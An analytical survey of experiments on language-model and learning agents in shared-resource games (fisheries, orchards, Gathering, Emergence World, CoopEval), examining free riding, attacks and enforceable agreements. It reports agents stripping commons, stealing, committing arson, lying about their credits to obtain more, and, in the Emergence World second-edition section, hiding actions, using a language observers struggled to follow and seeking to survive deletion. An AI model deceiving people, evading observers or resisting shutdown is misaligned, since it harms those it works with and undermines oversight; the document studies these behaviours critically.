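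The comparison does not fully support the paper's title. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini families, and they differed from the conventional models in many ways besides reasoning. The best comparison is between o3-mini's three settings, which differed only in reasoning effort. Average contributions rose with effort, while free riding fell from 7% at low effort to zero at medium, then rose to 30% at high. The high-effort and o1-preview figures each come from a single run, so they may not be typical. In another single run, the researchers described the game as a community project, and o1-mini's free riding fell from 69% to 46%.

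Later results don't fit a simple rule either. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, where the lake could not feed all five agents, extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all eleven groups that avoided starvation did so by removing members. The safest conclusion from *Corrupted by Reasoning* is that some reasoning models of early 2025 readily found the textbook argument for free riding and acted on it.

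### An orchard that no team saved

Games about fish and tokens are abstract, since an agent only has to name a number. In OpenSocialJax (October 2026), Guo and colleagues had agents walk around a map, find apples and clear waste under rules the agents had to work out. Five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps on one map. They could not exchange messages or see each other's scores. Each agent saw an 11-by-11 patch of squares and kept notes, which it condensed after each trial into a short list for the next one.

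In the orchard game, OpenHarvest, apples differ in colour and ripeness. Agents have to learn which stage of ripeness gives the highest reward for each colour, and how eating an apple at each stage affects regrowth.

No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Seven of the eight models stripped it early every time, and experience didn't make it last longer. Claude Opus 5.5's team kept it alive far longer because its agents waited for apples to grow back. They also earned the most, and their returns were among the most equal. The number of apples in this table is an estimate, calculated by dividing the average return by the average points per apple.

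| Model | Return per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent | Eaten at the best-paying stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13 | 46% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13 | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14 | 37% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 14 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 14 | 37% |
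| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 14 | 35% |

Claude's agents ate about 15% more apples than GPT-6 Sol's and got about 15% more points from each. So about half of their lead came from having more apples to eat, and the rest came from choosing the right moment to eat them. The two are connected because an apple left to ripen also helps its neighbours regrow. Knowledge of the payoffs alone doesn't explain the lead, since by the last trial GPT-6 Sol's agents knew 78% of them and Claude's knew 76%.

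The notes of Claude's agents show that they learned to leave apples for regrowth and later stopped doing so. After the first trial, an agent that had seen a patch die wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do." The rivals were other copies of Claude. One impatient agent can ruin a patch that four others have spared, which gives each of the four evidence that sparing apples is pointless. This could turn a group against restraint even if most of its members began by holding back.

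### How the cleaners dwindled

In the river game, OpenCleanup, returns rose sharply after the first trial because the agents no longer had to search for the tool recipes. GPT-6 Sol's agents, for instance, spent 30% of their steps exploring in the first trial and 3% after that.

For nearly every model, the cleaning then fell to fewer agents from trial to trial. The exception was the small Qwen3.5-4B, probably because its agents were still learning the recipes. The total amount of cleaning suggests that only some of these teams were dividing the labour sensibly. The teams run by Claude and Gemma kept cleaning almost as much as before, and their returns held up or rose. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less and earned less, which points to free riding. (GLM fell between the two, with slightly less cleaning and lower returns.)

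One agent in a GPT-6 Luna team recorded eating 39 apples in a trial without entering the river, and concluded that it could rely on the others to clean. A teammate recorded clearing 49 squares of waste in the same trial, spending 114 steps in or beside the river and eating nothing. In a GPT-6 Sol team, an agent that had cleared no waste noted that its harvest had risen from 12 apples to 44.

Guo and colleagues suggest that these agents gave their own harvesting too much credit because they saw only their own apples. That is plausible, but the agents were right about their own interests, since an agent does better in the orchard as long as others clean. The problem arises when several agents learn this at once. In the third trial of one run, a GPT-6 Sol agent that had never cleared a square saw no apples and all four teammates in the orchard with it, then set off to check the river.

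Agents do not always follow the plans in their notes. One GLM agent planned to clear a particular stretch of river early in the next trial, but then cleared no waste.

### One cooperator in mixed company

Guo and colleagues also formed a mixed team with one agent from each of Claude, GPT-6 Sol, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B. In the river game, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the five trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. In one run, Claude's agent wrote that a teammate never cleaned, but it kept clearing waste anyway. Claude's agent earned far less than Claude's agents did in an all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained most from being in the mixed team. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

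According to the same note, three other agents lightened waste so that it could be cleared. The shares may leave out this preparatory work, so Claude may have had more help than its share suggests.

In the orchard game, Claude lost its lead on the mixed team and earned about as much as everyone else. The team stripped the trees as fast as the other models' own teams did. Claude wrote that "apples held back mostly go to others" and stopped leaving them to regrow, though it still picked apples at their best stage. In one run it tried to zap the worst offender, which sends an agent away for 12 steps, but reported that this did not stop the offender.

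### Why one agent could save the river but not the orchard

The difference lies mainly in how the agents' actions add up. Let $c_i$ be the waste that agent $i$ clears per step and $w$ the waste that returns. The river stays clean enough if

$$\sum_i c_i \ge w$$

One hard-working agent can satisfy this alone if it can clear waste fast enough. The others don't help by standing in the orchard, but they don't undo its work either. Now let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s harvest and $g$ the amount that grows back. The stock holds steady only if

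$$\sum_i h_i \le g$$

An agent can help here only by reducing its own harvest, at most to zero. In the pond from the previous section, if four agents take 20 fish each and the fifth takes none, they remove 80 in the first month. The pond can replace only 50, so the stock falls to 40 the next month.

Guo and colleagues compared payoffs by telling some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In the orchard game, selfish agents earned more, however many of the others cared about the group. In the river game, a selfish agent among four cooperators also earned more than a fifth cooperator would have. But when all the others were selfish, an agent earned more by cooperating, because there was little to eat if no one cleaned the river. So an agent that expects no help has a reason to clean the river, but no reason to spare apples in the orchard.

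In SocialJax's version of Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, so one agent cleaning alone would have achieved nothing. By contrast, a restrained majority in a commons can sometimes make up for one greedy member. The four DeepSeek-V3 agents did this in GovSim, but they were able to reduce their own harvests and talk to the fifth agent.

### What the results say about a model's character

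The instructions make it hard to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 was generous and the other models selfish, because every agent was told that only the apples it ate itself counted for it. An agent that stripped a patch was therefore pursuing the goal it had been given. Claude may have cleaned the river in the mixed team for the same reason, even though cleaning could look like a sacrifice, since it ate more with a clean river than it would have with a dirty one. Self-interest also fits its behaviour in the orchard, where it held back while that seemed to benefit it and stopped holding back when it no longer did.

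If the other four agents strip every patch, a greedy agent will strip patches too, and so will an agent that holds back only when others do. To tell the two apart, a researcher could replace the other four with scripts that always leave three apples in a patch. The greedy agent would eat those apples, and the other would leave them.

The ban on messages also matters. Claude's copies had no way to propose a limit when they gave up on restraint, and GovSim suggests that such a proposal can help. But talk also gives agents new ways to take advantage of one another. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents a shared pool of the tokens they needed to keep running, and told them to live as long as possible. The experiment was informal, and the post describes only two runs. In one, the agents raced to empty the pool, then used their message board to plan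 how to take tokens from each other. In the other, the pool refilled on a fixed schedule regardless of how much the agents left in it, so restraint could not have made it grow.

Unfamiliar rules are less likely to explain poor results in the orchard, where the prompt described the danger of eating a patch bare. They matter more at the river, where even a willing agent cannot clean without a working recipe. The models' reasoning settings also differed. Claude ran at a medium setting, while DeepSeek, one of the two models that almost stopped cleaning in the mixed team, ran with reasoning switched off. The ranking could change under other settings, since it is based on only three maps and one mixed team.

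Rehm provides the strongest evidence that such results do not reflect a fixed character. In that study, models voted on a law that would permanently remove one agent from the fishery. When the law named the voter itself, adding one sentence could raise approval from 2.5% to 91%. Appeals to the community raised approval of the voter's own removal far more than approval of a peer's. Approval of both fell when the sentence said that the removed agent would die, and fell more when it said that removal required due process.

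These effects depended on scarcity. Results from the five versions of the ballot that Rehm compared most closely differed by no more than 9 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but by nearly 90 when the lake could not feed everyone. A test with plentiful resources could therefore miss how strongly the wording of an agent's instructions affects its behavior when resources run short.

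## Taking, excluding and attacking: competition for a scarce resource

In the fishery and the orchard, agents competed mainly by taking more. Many game worlds also let an agent shut its rivals out or hurt them. At the ore patch, A could dig faster than B, fence the patch, or break B's tools. If there is plenty of ore, A's faster digging doesn't reduce what B can get. A fence deprives B of its share of the patch, but B can still dig elsewhere. Breaking B's tools stops B from digging anywhere, and it helps A only if A can use the ore that B would have dug.

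### When an attack pays for itself

Suppose an orchard grows $g$ apples per step and an agent can pick at most $c$. An unpicked apple blocks the growth of a new one, so apples don't pile up. A and B share the crop equally, so each picks $g/2$, or $c$ if there are more apples than the two can handle. A can also stop picking for $k$ steps to chase B and knock it out of the game for $T$ steps. While B is away, A picks $g$ or $c$, whichever is smaller. When apples are short ($g < 2c$), the attack pays if

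$$T\left(\min(g, c) - \frac{g}{2}\right) > k\,\frac{g}{2}$$

The left side is the extra fruit A gets during B's absence, and the right side is the fruit A misses during the chase. Both conditions for a profitable attack follow from this. B must stay away for longer than the chase took ($T > k$), and the orchard must not be too rich:

$$g < \frac{2cT}{T + k}$$

With $c = 1$ and a chase of 10 steps, the figures are:

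| Apples grown per step | Each picks when both are present | A picks alone | B must stay away for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10 steps |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 steps |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 30 steps |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 90 steps |
| 2.0 or more | 1 | 1 | No absence is long enough |

In a rich orchard, A can't pick the apples that B leaves behind, so it gains nothing from B's absence.

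The game's designer sets how long an attacked agent stays out of play. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) used a fruit-gathering game in which two hits remove an agent for 20 frames. If the chase takes 10 steps, an attack would give the attacker a net gain in orchards that grow fewer than 1.33 apples per step. In the harvesting game of *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), one hit removes an agent for 50 steps, which would raise that threshold to 1.67 apples per step.

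Extra rivals make attacking less attractive. If $N$ agents share a poor orchard ($g \le c$) and A removes one of them, A's share rises only from $g/N$ to $g/(N-1)$. The attack is then worthwhile only if $T > k(N-1)$, so with nine rivals the victim must stay away nine times as long as with one. The other remaining agents gain as much as A without chasing anyone, which makes the attack a public good for everyone except the victim. In the 2021 harvesting game, each removal also helps the remaining agents by leaving fewer of them to strip the patches.

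A fence works the other way. If A spends $m$ steps building one and then has the poor orchard to itself for $L$ steps, the fence pays if

$$L > \frac{m}{N-1}$$

With one rival, a fence that takes 90 steps to build must last more than 90 steps for A to gain from it. With nine rivals, it only has to last more than 10, because A gains all nine of their shares at once. This assumes that nobody tears the fence down and that A can pick the whole crop. If the orchard grows five times what A can pick, a fence wastes most of the fruit, and A gains nothing if the other agents were already leaving as much as it could pick.

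Picking faster gets an agent more apples in both rich and poor orchards, but the extra apples would have stayed on the trees in a rich orchard, while in a poor one B would have picked them. Suppose A and B start at the same speed in a poor orchard and divide the crop in proportion to speed. If A doubles its speed, it gets two thirds of the crop and B gets one third. If B then doubles its speed too, both return to half, and whatever extra effort they put into picking faster gains them nothing.

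### When both agents attack

B can also retaliate. Suppose the orchard grows 1.5 apples per step, a chase takes 10 steps and a victim stays away for 40. The table shows average apples per step for A and then B, assuming two attackers take turns knocking each other out.

| | B only picks | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A only picks** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **A attacks** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

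An attacker with a peaceful rival spends 10 of every 50 steps chasing it and has the orchard to itself for the other 40, so it averages 0.8. The rival picks only during the chases. If both attack, only one of them is picking at any time, so a third of the crop goes to waste. Whatever the other does, each agent does better by attacking, but both do worse when both attack than when neither does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both greed and fear give an agent reason to attack.

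### Gathering

Learning agents were in much the same position in Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017. Two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and an eaten apple returns after a fixed number of frames. Each agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hits don't add or subtract points, so the only reason to fire is to get more apples.

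Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to return and how long a rival stayed away. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more often where apples were scarce or absences long. The researchers call the length of the absence the "conflict cost", which describes it from the victim's side, since a longer absence makes an attack more worthwhile for the attacker.

The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the rate of fire, the rate almost always rose. An attacker gives up apples now to get more later, and agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more. The exception was a world with more apples than one agent could collect, where even these agents left each other alone. The orchard calculation predicts both results.

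To find out what kind of dilemma the agents faced, the researchers took peaceful agents from the easy worlds and aggressive ones from the harsh worlds and played them against each other. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents typically knocked each other out in turn, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had the apples to itself.

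The study measures aggression by how often an agent fires while both agents are in the game. This counts shots rather than hits, so an agent with poor aim can look more aggressive than one that needs only two shots. Some shots are also random, because even at the end of training, agents chose one action in ten at random from eight options. About 1.25% of their actions were therefore random shots. Neither problem is likely to explain the effect of scarcity, since the same rules applied in every world.

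### Why larger networks attacked more

Agents with larger neural networks also fired more often in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because attacking is harder to learn than collecting apples. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack, it has to find a moving target, line up with it and hit it twice. A small network may never learn to do that well, so the result need not mean that more capable agents are inherently more aggressive.

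The other game, Wolfpack, supports this explanation. Two wolves chase a prey, and each earns more if both are close by when one of them catches it. Cooperating is the harder policy here because a wolf has to take its partner's position into account. Larger networks hunted alone less often. In both games, larger networks showed more of the more complicated behaviour, which was attack in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

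The evidence comes from only two games, and the explanation was proposed after the results were known. A direct test would be to make attacking easy, for instance by adding an action that turns the agent towards its rival and fires. If small networks then attacked as often as large ones, the difficulty of aiming would explain the gap. If large networks still attacked more, they would probably be better at something else, such as learning that they can collect more apples while a rival is gone.

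Agents also attacked less when they trained on a larger store of past play. Leibo and colleagues think this is because extra experience helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim, so an agent can attack less because its rival has become harder to hit.

The objection is about network size, and it mostly doesn't affect the finding on scarcity, because the agents in rich and poor worlds had networks of the same size. But it does limit what we can infer from Gathering about language models, because a harness can offer an attack as a single named command, which is then no harder to carry out than waving.

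### Sides that share a base

Strategy games add teams to this contest. In StarCraft II, each side's workers collect minerals and gas to pay for buildings and soldiers, and a side wins by destroying its opponent's buildings. Lux AI, a series of programming competitions, has a similar structure. In its first season, in 2021, workers gathered fuel to keep their cities alive through the night, and the side with the most city squares at the end won. The game had no weapons, so a side competed by collecting faster or occupying ground its rival needed. The second season added heavy robots that could crush lighter ones.

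Neural MMO is a large survival world where agents need food and water and can fight one another. In competitions in 2022, sixteen teams of eight agents shared one map.

Agents that win or lose as a side face the difficulties of sharing a base. When they have only one rival side, the game is zero-sum. This changes the case for attacking, because the rival's loss is worth as much to them as an equal gain of their own.

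Suppose each side has four workers that each mine 10 ore an hour. One worker leaves to raid the enemy and keeps two enemy workers from mining for an hour. Its own side's output falls from 40 to 30, and the enemy's falls from 40 to 20. The raid costs the raider's side 10 ore but gives it a 10-ore lead, so it is worthwhile if the side wants to be ahead rather than just to collect ore. The lead is the same however much ore is in the ground, so abundance would not prevent this raid, although it prevented attacks in Gathering. With sixteen sides, the raid is less attractive because the raider and its victim both fall behind the fourteen that kept mining.

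The raiders also have to agree on who goes. If all four workers reason alike and set off together, nobody mines.

Success in these games is often weak evidence of teamwork. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that outranked 99.8% of ranked human StarCraft II players in 2019, controlled its whole side by itself. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, also from 2019, gives each soldier its own agent and rewards the agents as a team, but it leaves out mining and building. Even in a game where a team of agents runs a whole base, a win rate or Elo rating combines skill at competing with the other side and skill at cooperating within one's own. A side could win through good raids even if its miners block each other at the ore.

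### Ten agents that need energy

Emergence World puts language models in a survival world without fixed sides. Emergence AI, a company that builds agent systems for businesses, released the first edition in May 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 places and over 120 tools, where ten agents live for 15 days. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask for credits or steal them.

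The company ran five such worlds with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The crime and survivor counts below come from the company's web account, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the shares of actions come from the paper.

| World | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Violations as a share of actions |
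|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5.3% |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within seven days | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0.0% |

The Gemini and Grok worlds both had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, based on ten agents in each. The Gemini world had nearly four times as many crimes in total, but it also lasted nearly four times as long. The Grok rate would be higher if it accounted for agents that died along the way.

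Worlds with more crime didn't consistently lose more agents either. All the agents survived in the world with the most crimes, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes and died because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. Punches can't kill in Emergence World, where agents die when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them. Violence may have distracted the Grok agents from earning credits, but the crime count doesn't show that it did.

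### What the crimes gained

Theft is the only crime that brings an agent credits. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts in the Gemini world, which leaves at most 65 thefts among the 683 crimes, or about one in ten. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to 10 credits, so an agent can gain from theft even when credits are plentiful.

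Arson is a poor way to compete because a burning building keeps everyone out for four hours, including the arsonist. It could help the arsonist only if rivals needed the building more than the arsonist did.

The agents had to maintain their "influence" as well as their energy. Their instructions listed ways to raise influence, including publishing good articles and asserting "social dominance" by punching, threatening, kissing or hugging. The same passage said that physical violence was criminal, so an agent that punched a neighbour broke a rule by using a method its prompt had recommended. Most of the recorded crimes are better evidence of how a model handles contradictory instructions than of how it competes for scarce energy.

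Some agents lied to get credits, and the crime count doesn't include these lies. An agent that still had credits would tell its neighbours that it had none and was about to shut down, and ask each of them for one. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the ledger and confirmed 18 such lies in the Claude world, which had the lowest crime count. They confirmed 7 in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world.

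That comparison is also less dramatic than it sounds. A lie told to five neighbours counts as five messages. The 29 messages flagged in the Claude world came from about six episodes, and 11 of them were from declared experiments in deception. The Grok agents had only a few days to lie. The classifier that flagged the messages was a Gemini model, and it may have missed more in the Gemini world.

### How to count a crime

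The paper counts a crime each time an agent successfully uses a tool for punching, stealing or arson. This is simple to check in a log, but it gives a punch the same weight as burning down the library, and a feud of 40 punches between two agents adds 40 crimes.

The published crime counts for the mixed world don't agree. The web account gives 352 crimes, while the paper's table by agent adds up to 237. A classifier that also counted lies, attempts and mentions of past crimes reached 600. The table includes a threat, although the definition excludes threats. It lists 28 arsons by one agent, Flora, but the paper's account of Flora's behaviour says 56. These discrepancies may be errors or different ways of counting. They don't affect the broad contrast between Gemini and Claude, but they make smaller differences hard to trust.

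### What happened to the Claude agents in the mixed world

Emergence AI concludes that agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours, because Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but turned to threats and theft in the mixed world. However, only one of the two Claude agents there committed any offences during the run. That agent, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions. On the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned down its home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

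Retaliation fits this better than a gradual change of norms, since all three acts had the same target and came after that target committed arson. The figures for Kade alone are too small to show a change. In the Claude-only world, the agent with Kade's role took 1,826 actions without an offence, but there was about a one in four chance of that even at the mixed-world rate. None of the ten agents in the Claude-only world committed a crime, which is stronger evidence that the presence of other models affected behaviour. It doesn't show whether the Claude agents in the mixed world had picked up a habit or were responding to an attack.

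The Grok agents changed far more. They broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the Grok-only world and 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained them. Another possible explanation is that they met fewer neighbours who hit back. In the Grok-only world, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim retaliated within the minute, and by the end of the day five agents had broken the rules.

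Flora and Mira, two agents running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the mixed world. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the two had declared themselves romantic partners before they began setting fires. A third Gemini agent committed only three offences, although its role instructions were to create conflict and use physical confrontation. Agents running the same model in the same town can evidently behave very differently, so the crime count for Gemini in this world mostly reflects what Flora and Mira did.

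### What invited the crimes

Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. They described arson as an extreme crime, to be used only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which is both a warning and a suggestion for a role. Several of the assigned roles also encouraged hostile behaviour. The intelligence specialist was to take what it could, and the resource strategist could use its credits to destabilise rivals. In the prompt, they also urged every agent to act rather than talk.

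These texts were the same in all five worlds, so they can't explain why Gemini agents committed offences and Claude agents didn't. But they mean we can't infer from the absolute numbers how agents with ordinary instructions would behave. Each agent's prompt also named the model it ran on, which might have led some agents to act out what they had read about that model.

A fairer test of competition would vary one thing at a time. Researchers could remove punching from the list of ways to gain influence in one version and double the supply of credits in another. If scarcity drives the thefts, they should fall with the larger supply, as firing did in Gathering, while the punches should depend more on the wording about influence.

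### One run per world, and a company with a product

The published figures come from one run per world, which Emergence AI chose as representative. The company ran each configuration several times and says the overall pattern held, but it doesn't give the number of runs or the results of the others. One early punch can start a feud that involves half the town, so events within a run aren't independent, and each model in effect has a sample of one.

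Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of the AI company Pathway, told Live Science that the danger is "overinterpreting single runs". Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University said in the same article that open-ended worlds make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. Akkil and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim to rank the models, and for most of the developers they used smaller, cheaper versions instead of the flagships. All four models are now out of date.

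The web account makes stronger claims than the paper. It concludes that purely neural methods cannot reliably constrain agents and that autonomous systems need formally verified safety, meaning software with mathematically proven limits on what an agent can do. Verdict quotes Emergence's chief executive, Satya Nitta, making the same argument. The company sells agent systems, so it benefits commercially from a finding that models alone are unsafe. The experiment didn't test formally verified safety, because none of its five worlds had such limits and the criminal tools worked in all of them.

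The company's interest is a reason to check the results rather than dismiss them. It has made checking easier by releasing its prompts and logs, and much of the case against taking the crime counts literally comes from material the company published.

### The second edition

Emergence released a second edition in September 2026. According to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), it ran for 16 days in seven identical worlds, each with different agents, including ones based on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This time the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. They report that agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide their actions and developed a language that human observers found hard to follow. When agents believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

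In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. In the orchard calculation, this would be like chasing away a rival who never returns, with the effort shared among everyone who votes. Permanently removing an agent can therefore be worthwhile even when it takes long persuasion, provided that the survivors can use what the victim would have consumed. It isn't clear that the voters were after the victim's share. They may simply have believed what they were told, in which case their mistake was failing to check it.

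Barkley gives no counts by model, so the second edition can't show whether newer agents steal or fight less than the May agents did. Even with counts, the staged shocks would complicate the comparison. Running the same seven worlds without the shocks would show how much of the lying and voting the agents did unprompted.

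## Agreements between agents, and what makes them hold

Agents that keep emptying a lake or knocking each other out of an orchard can try to agree on limits. If the game only lets them send messages, they have to rely on cheap talk, meaning messages that senders lose nothing by sending and that bind nobody. A promise is cheap talk about the sender's future actions, such as "I will take 10 fish". Talk ended Gemini's deadlocks in DPBench and helped the fishing agents in GovSim, but it is less reliable when an agent gains by breaking a promise. Designers can change such an agent's goals, as the training methods based on envy and guilt did, or keep its goals and change what happens when it breaks a promise.

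### Backing a promise

Suppose A and B promise to share a mine. Each then decides separately whether to keep the promise (cooperate) or break it (defect). Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B. A promise to cooperate changes none of these numbers, so two agents that care only about their own payoffs can both make that promise and still both defect, earning 1 each.

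A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule. If the game fines every defector an amount $f$, cooperation becomes the better reply to cooperation when

$$3 > 5 - f, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad f > 2$$

A fine above 1 is enough to make cooperation the better reply to defection. With a fine of 1.5, A would no longer defect out of fear but could still defect out of greed, because it would earn 3.5 by defecting against a cooperator. The fine must also be larger if some defectors escape. If the game catches only half of them, the average penalty is $f/2$, so the fine must exceed 4.

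In a binding contract, the agents agree on terms that a court or a program enforces. Suppose A and B sign a contract that makes any defector pay the other agent 2.5. If A defects alone, both end up with 2.5, so A would have done better by cooperating. If both defect, the payments cancel and each has 1, so either would have done better by cooperating and collecting the 2.5. A fine could have had the same effect, but under the contract the payment compensates the victim.

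A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that hands its decision over. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. These are A's payoffs:

| | B delegates | B cooperates by itself | B defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **A defects by itself** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A earns at least as much by delegating as by defecting, and earns more if B delegates too. The agreement needs no fines or later rounds, but the agents have to trust the mediator to follow its announced plan.

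### When there may be another round

Agents can also enforce a promise themselves if they keep meeting. Under a strategy called grim trigger, an agent cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for ever. Let $\delta$ be the probability that another round follows. Against a partner that plays grim trigger, always cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

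which simplifies to $\delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. With an 80% chance of another round, the game lasts five rounds on average. Cooperating throughout then earns 15, while defecting earns 5 at once and about 4 more over the rest of the game, for a total of 9.

This makes promises more useful, because neither agent gains by breaking its word if the other keeps it. But mutual defection can also last, since an agent that cooperates first with a constant defector earns 4 in total instead of 5. A promise can help a pair choose cooperation instead. It still doesn't prove what the sender intends, because an agent that plans to defect earns 9 if its partner believes the promise and 5 if not.

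Repetition is a poor way to enforce agreements when everyone knows which round is the last. Defection in that round can't be punished later, so a careful reasoner expects it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't secure cooperation in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents that reason alike may also break an agreement together. In an Anthropic experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.

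Grim trigger is also a harsh way to treat a language model, which may defect once because it misread a message. A pair could instead punish a defection by defecting for two rounds and then return to cooperation. Each punishment round costs the defector 2, the amount it gained by cheating, so the threat works if

$$\delta + \delta^2 \ge 1$$

or $\delta$ is at least about 0.62. A single punishment round isn't enough unless the next round is certain.

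Reputation extends this to agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. If C can see that A cheated B, C can refuse to cooperate with A. However, C's record then shows a defection, and another agent, D, needs to know about A's past to tell that C was punishing A for cheating. An agent that never punishes has a cleaner record but leaves the punishing to others.

### Four kinds of arrangement, six models

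Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts using the same models and games. They used four dilemmas:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 2 each, mutual defection earns 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. The threshold for grim trigger is again one half.
- In a public-goods game, three players each keep or contribute one point. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.
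- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets 2 dollars extra and the other loses 2. If they name the same price, both simply receive it. Naming 4 against a partner's 5 earns 6, but then 3 is the best answer to 4, and careful reasoning leads both players down to 2.

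The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points. They ran nearly every combination of players three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

In the repeated and reputation games, another round followed with probability 0.8, and the agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Players in the reputation games changed partners every round. One version showed them only their partner's record, while the other also showed the records of past partners. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the group voted, and the agents played under the winning proposal.

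In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average with all six models equally common | Average after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
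| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, five of the six models defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public-goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases. The Qwen model and the non-reasoning version of Gemini were among those that defected, which weakens the idea from 2025 that reasoning makes models free-ride. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

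The differences between the arrangements are harder to explain. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of them can support full cooperation among rational players, as long as another round is likely enough in the arrangements that depend on repeated play. But universal defection is also stable under all of them, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome real agents will reach. One likely reason mediators and contracts did better is that agents don't need to trust each other as much to use them. In the example with the mine, A can safely delegate even if B defects, whereas A loses something by cooperating in a repeated game if B always defects.

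Reputation did worst, although a related experiment with people had found more giving under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of the models' explanations in the reputation games. The models also cooperated more when they saw a shorter history and when another round was less likely. An agent has less reason to protect its reputation when the game is likely to end soon, so the models were apparently not making the calculation that is supposed to make reputation work. Extra detail about past partners didn't help either, though the gap between 0.32 and 0.23 is smaller than both reported uncertainties (0.14 and 0.10).

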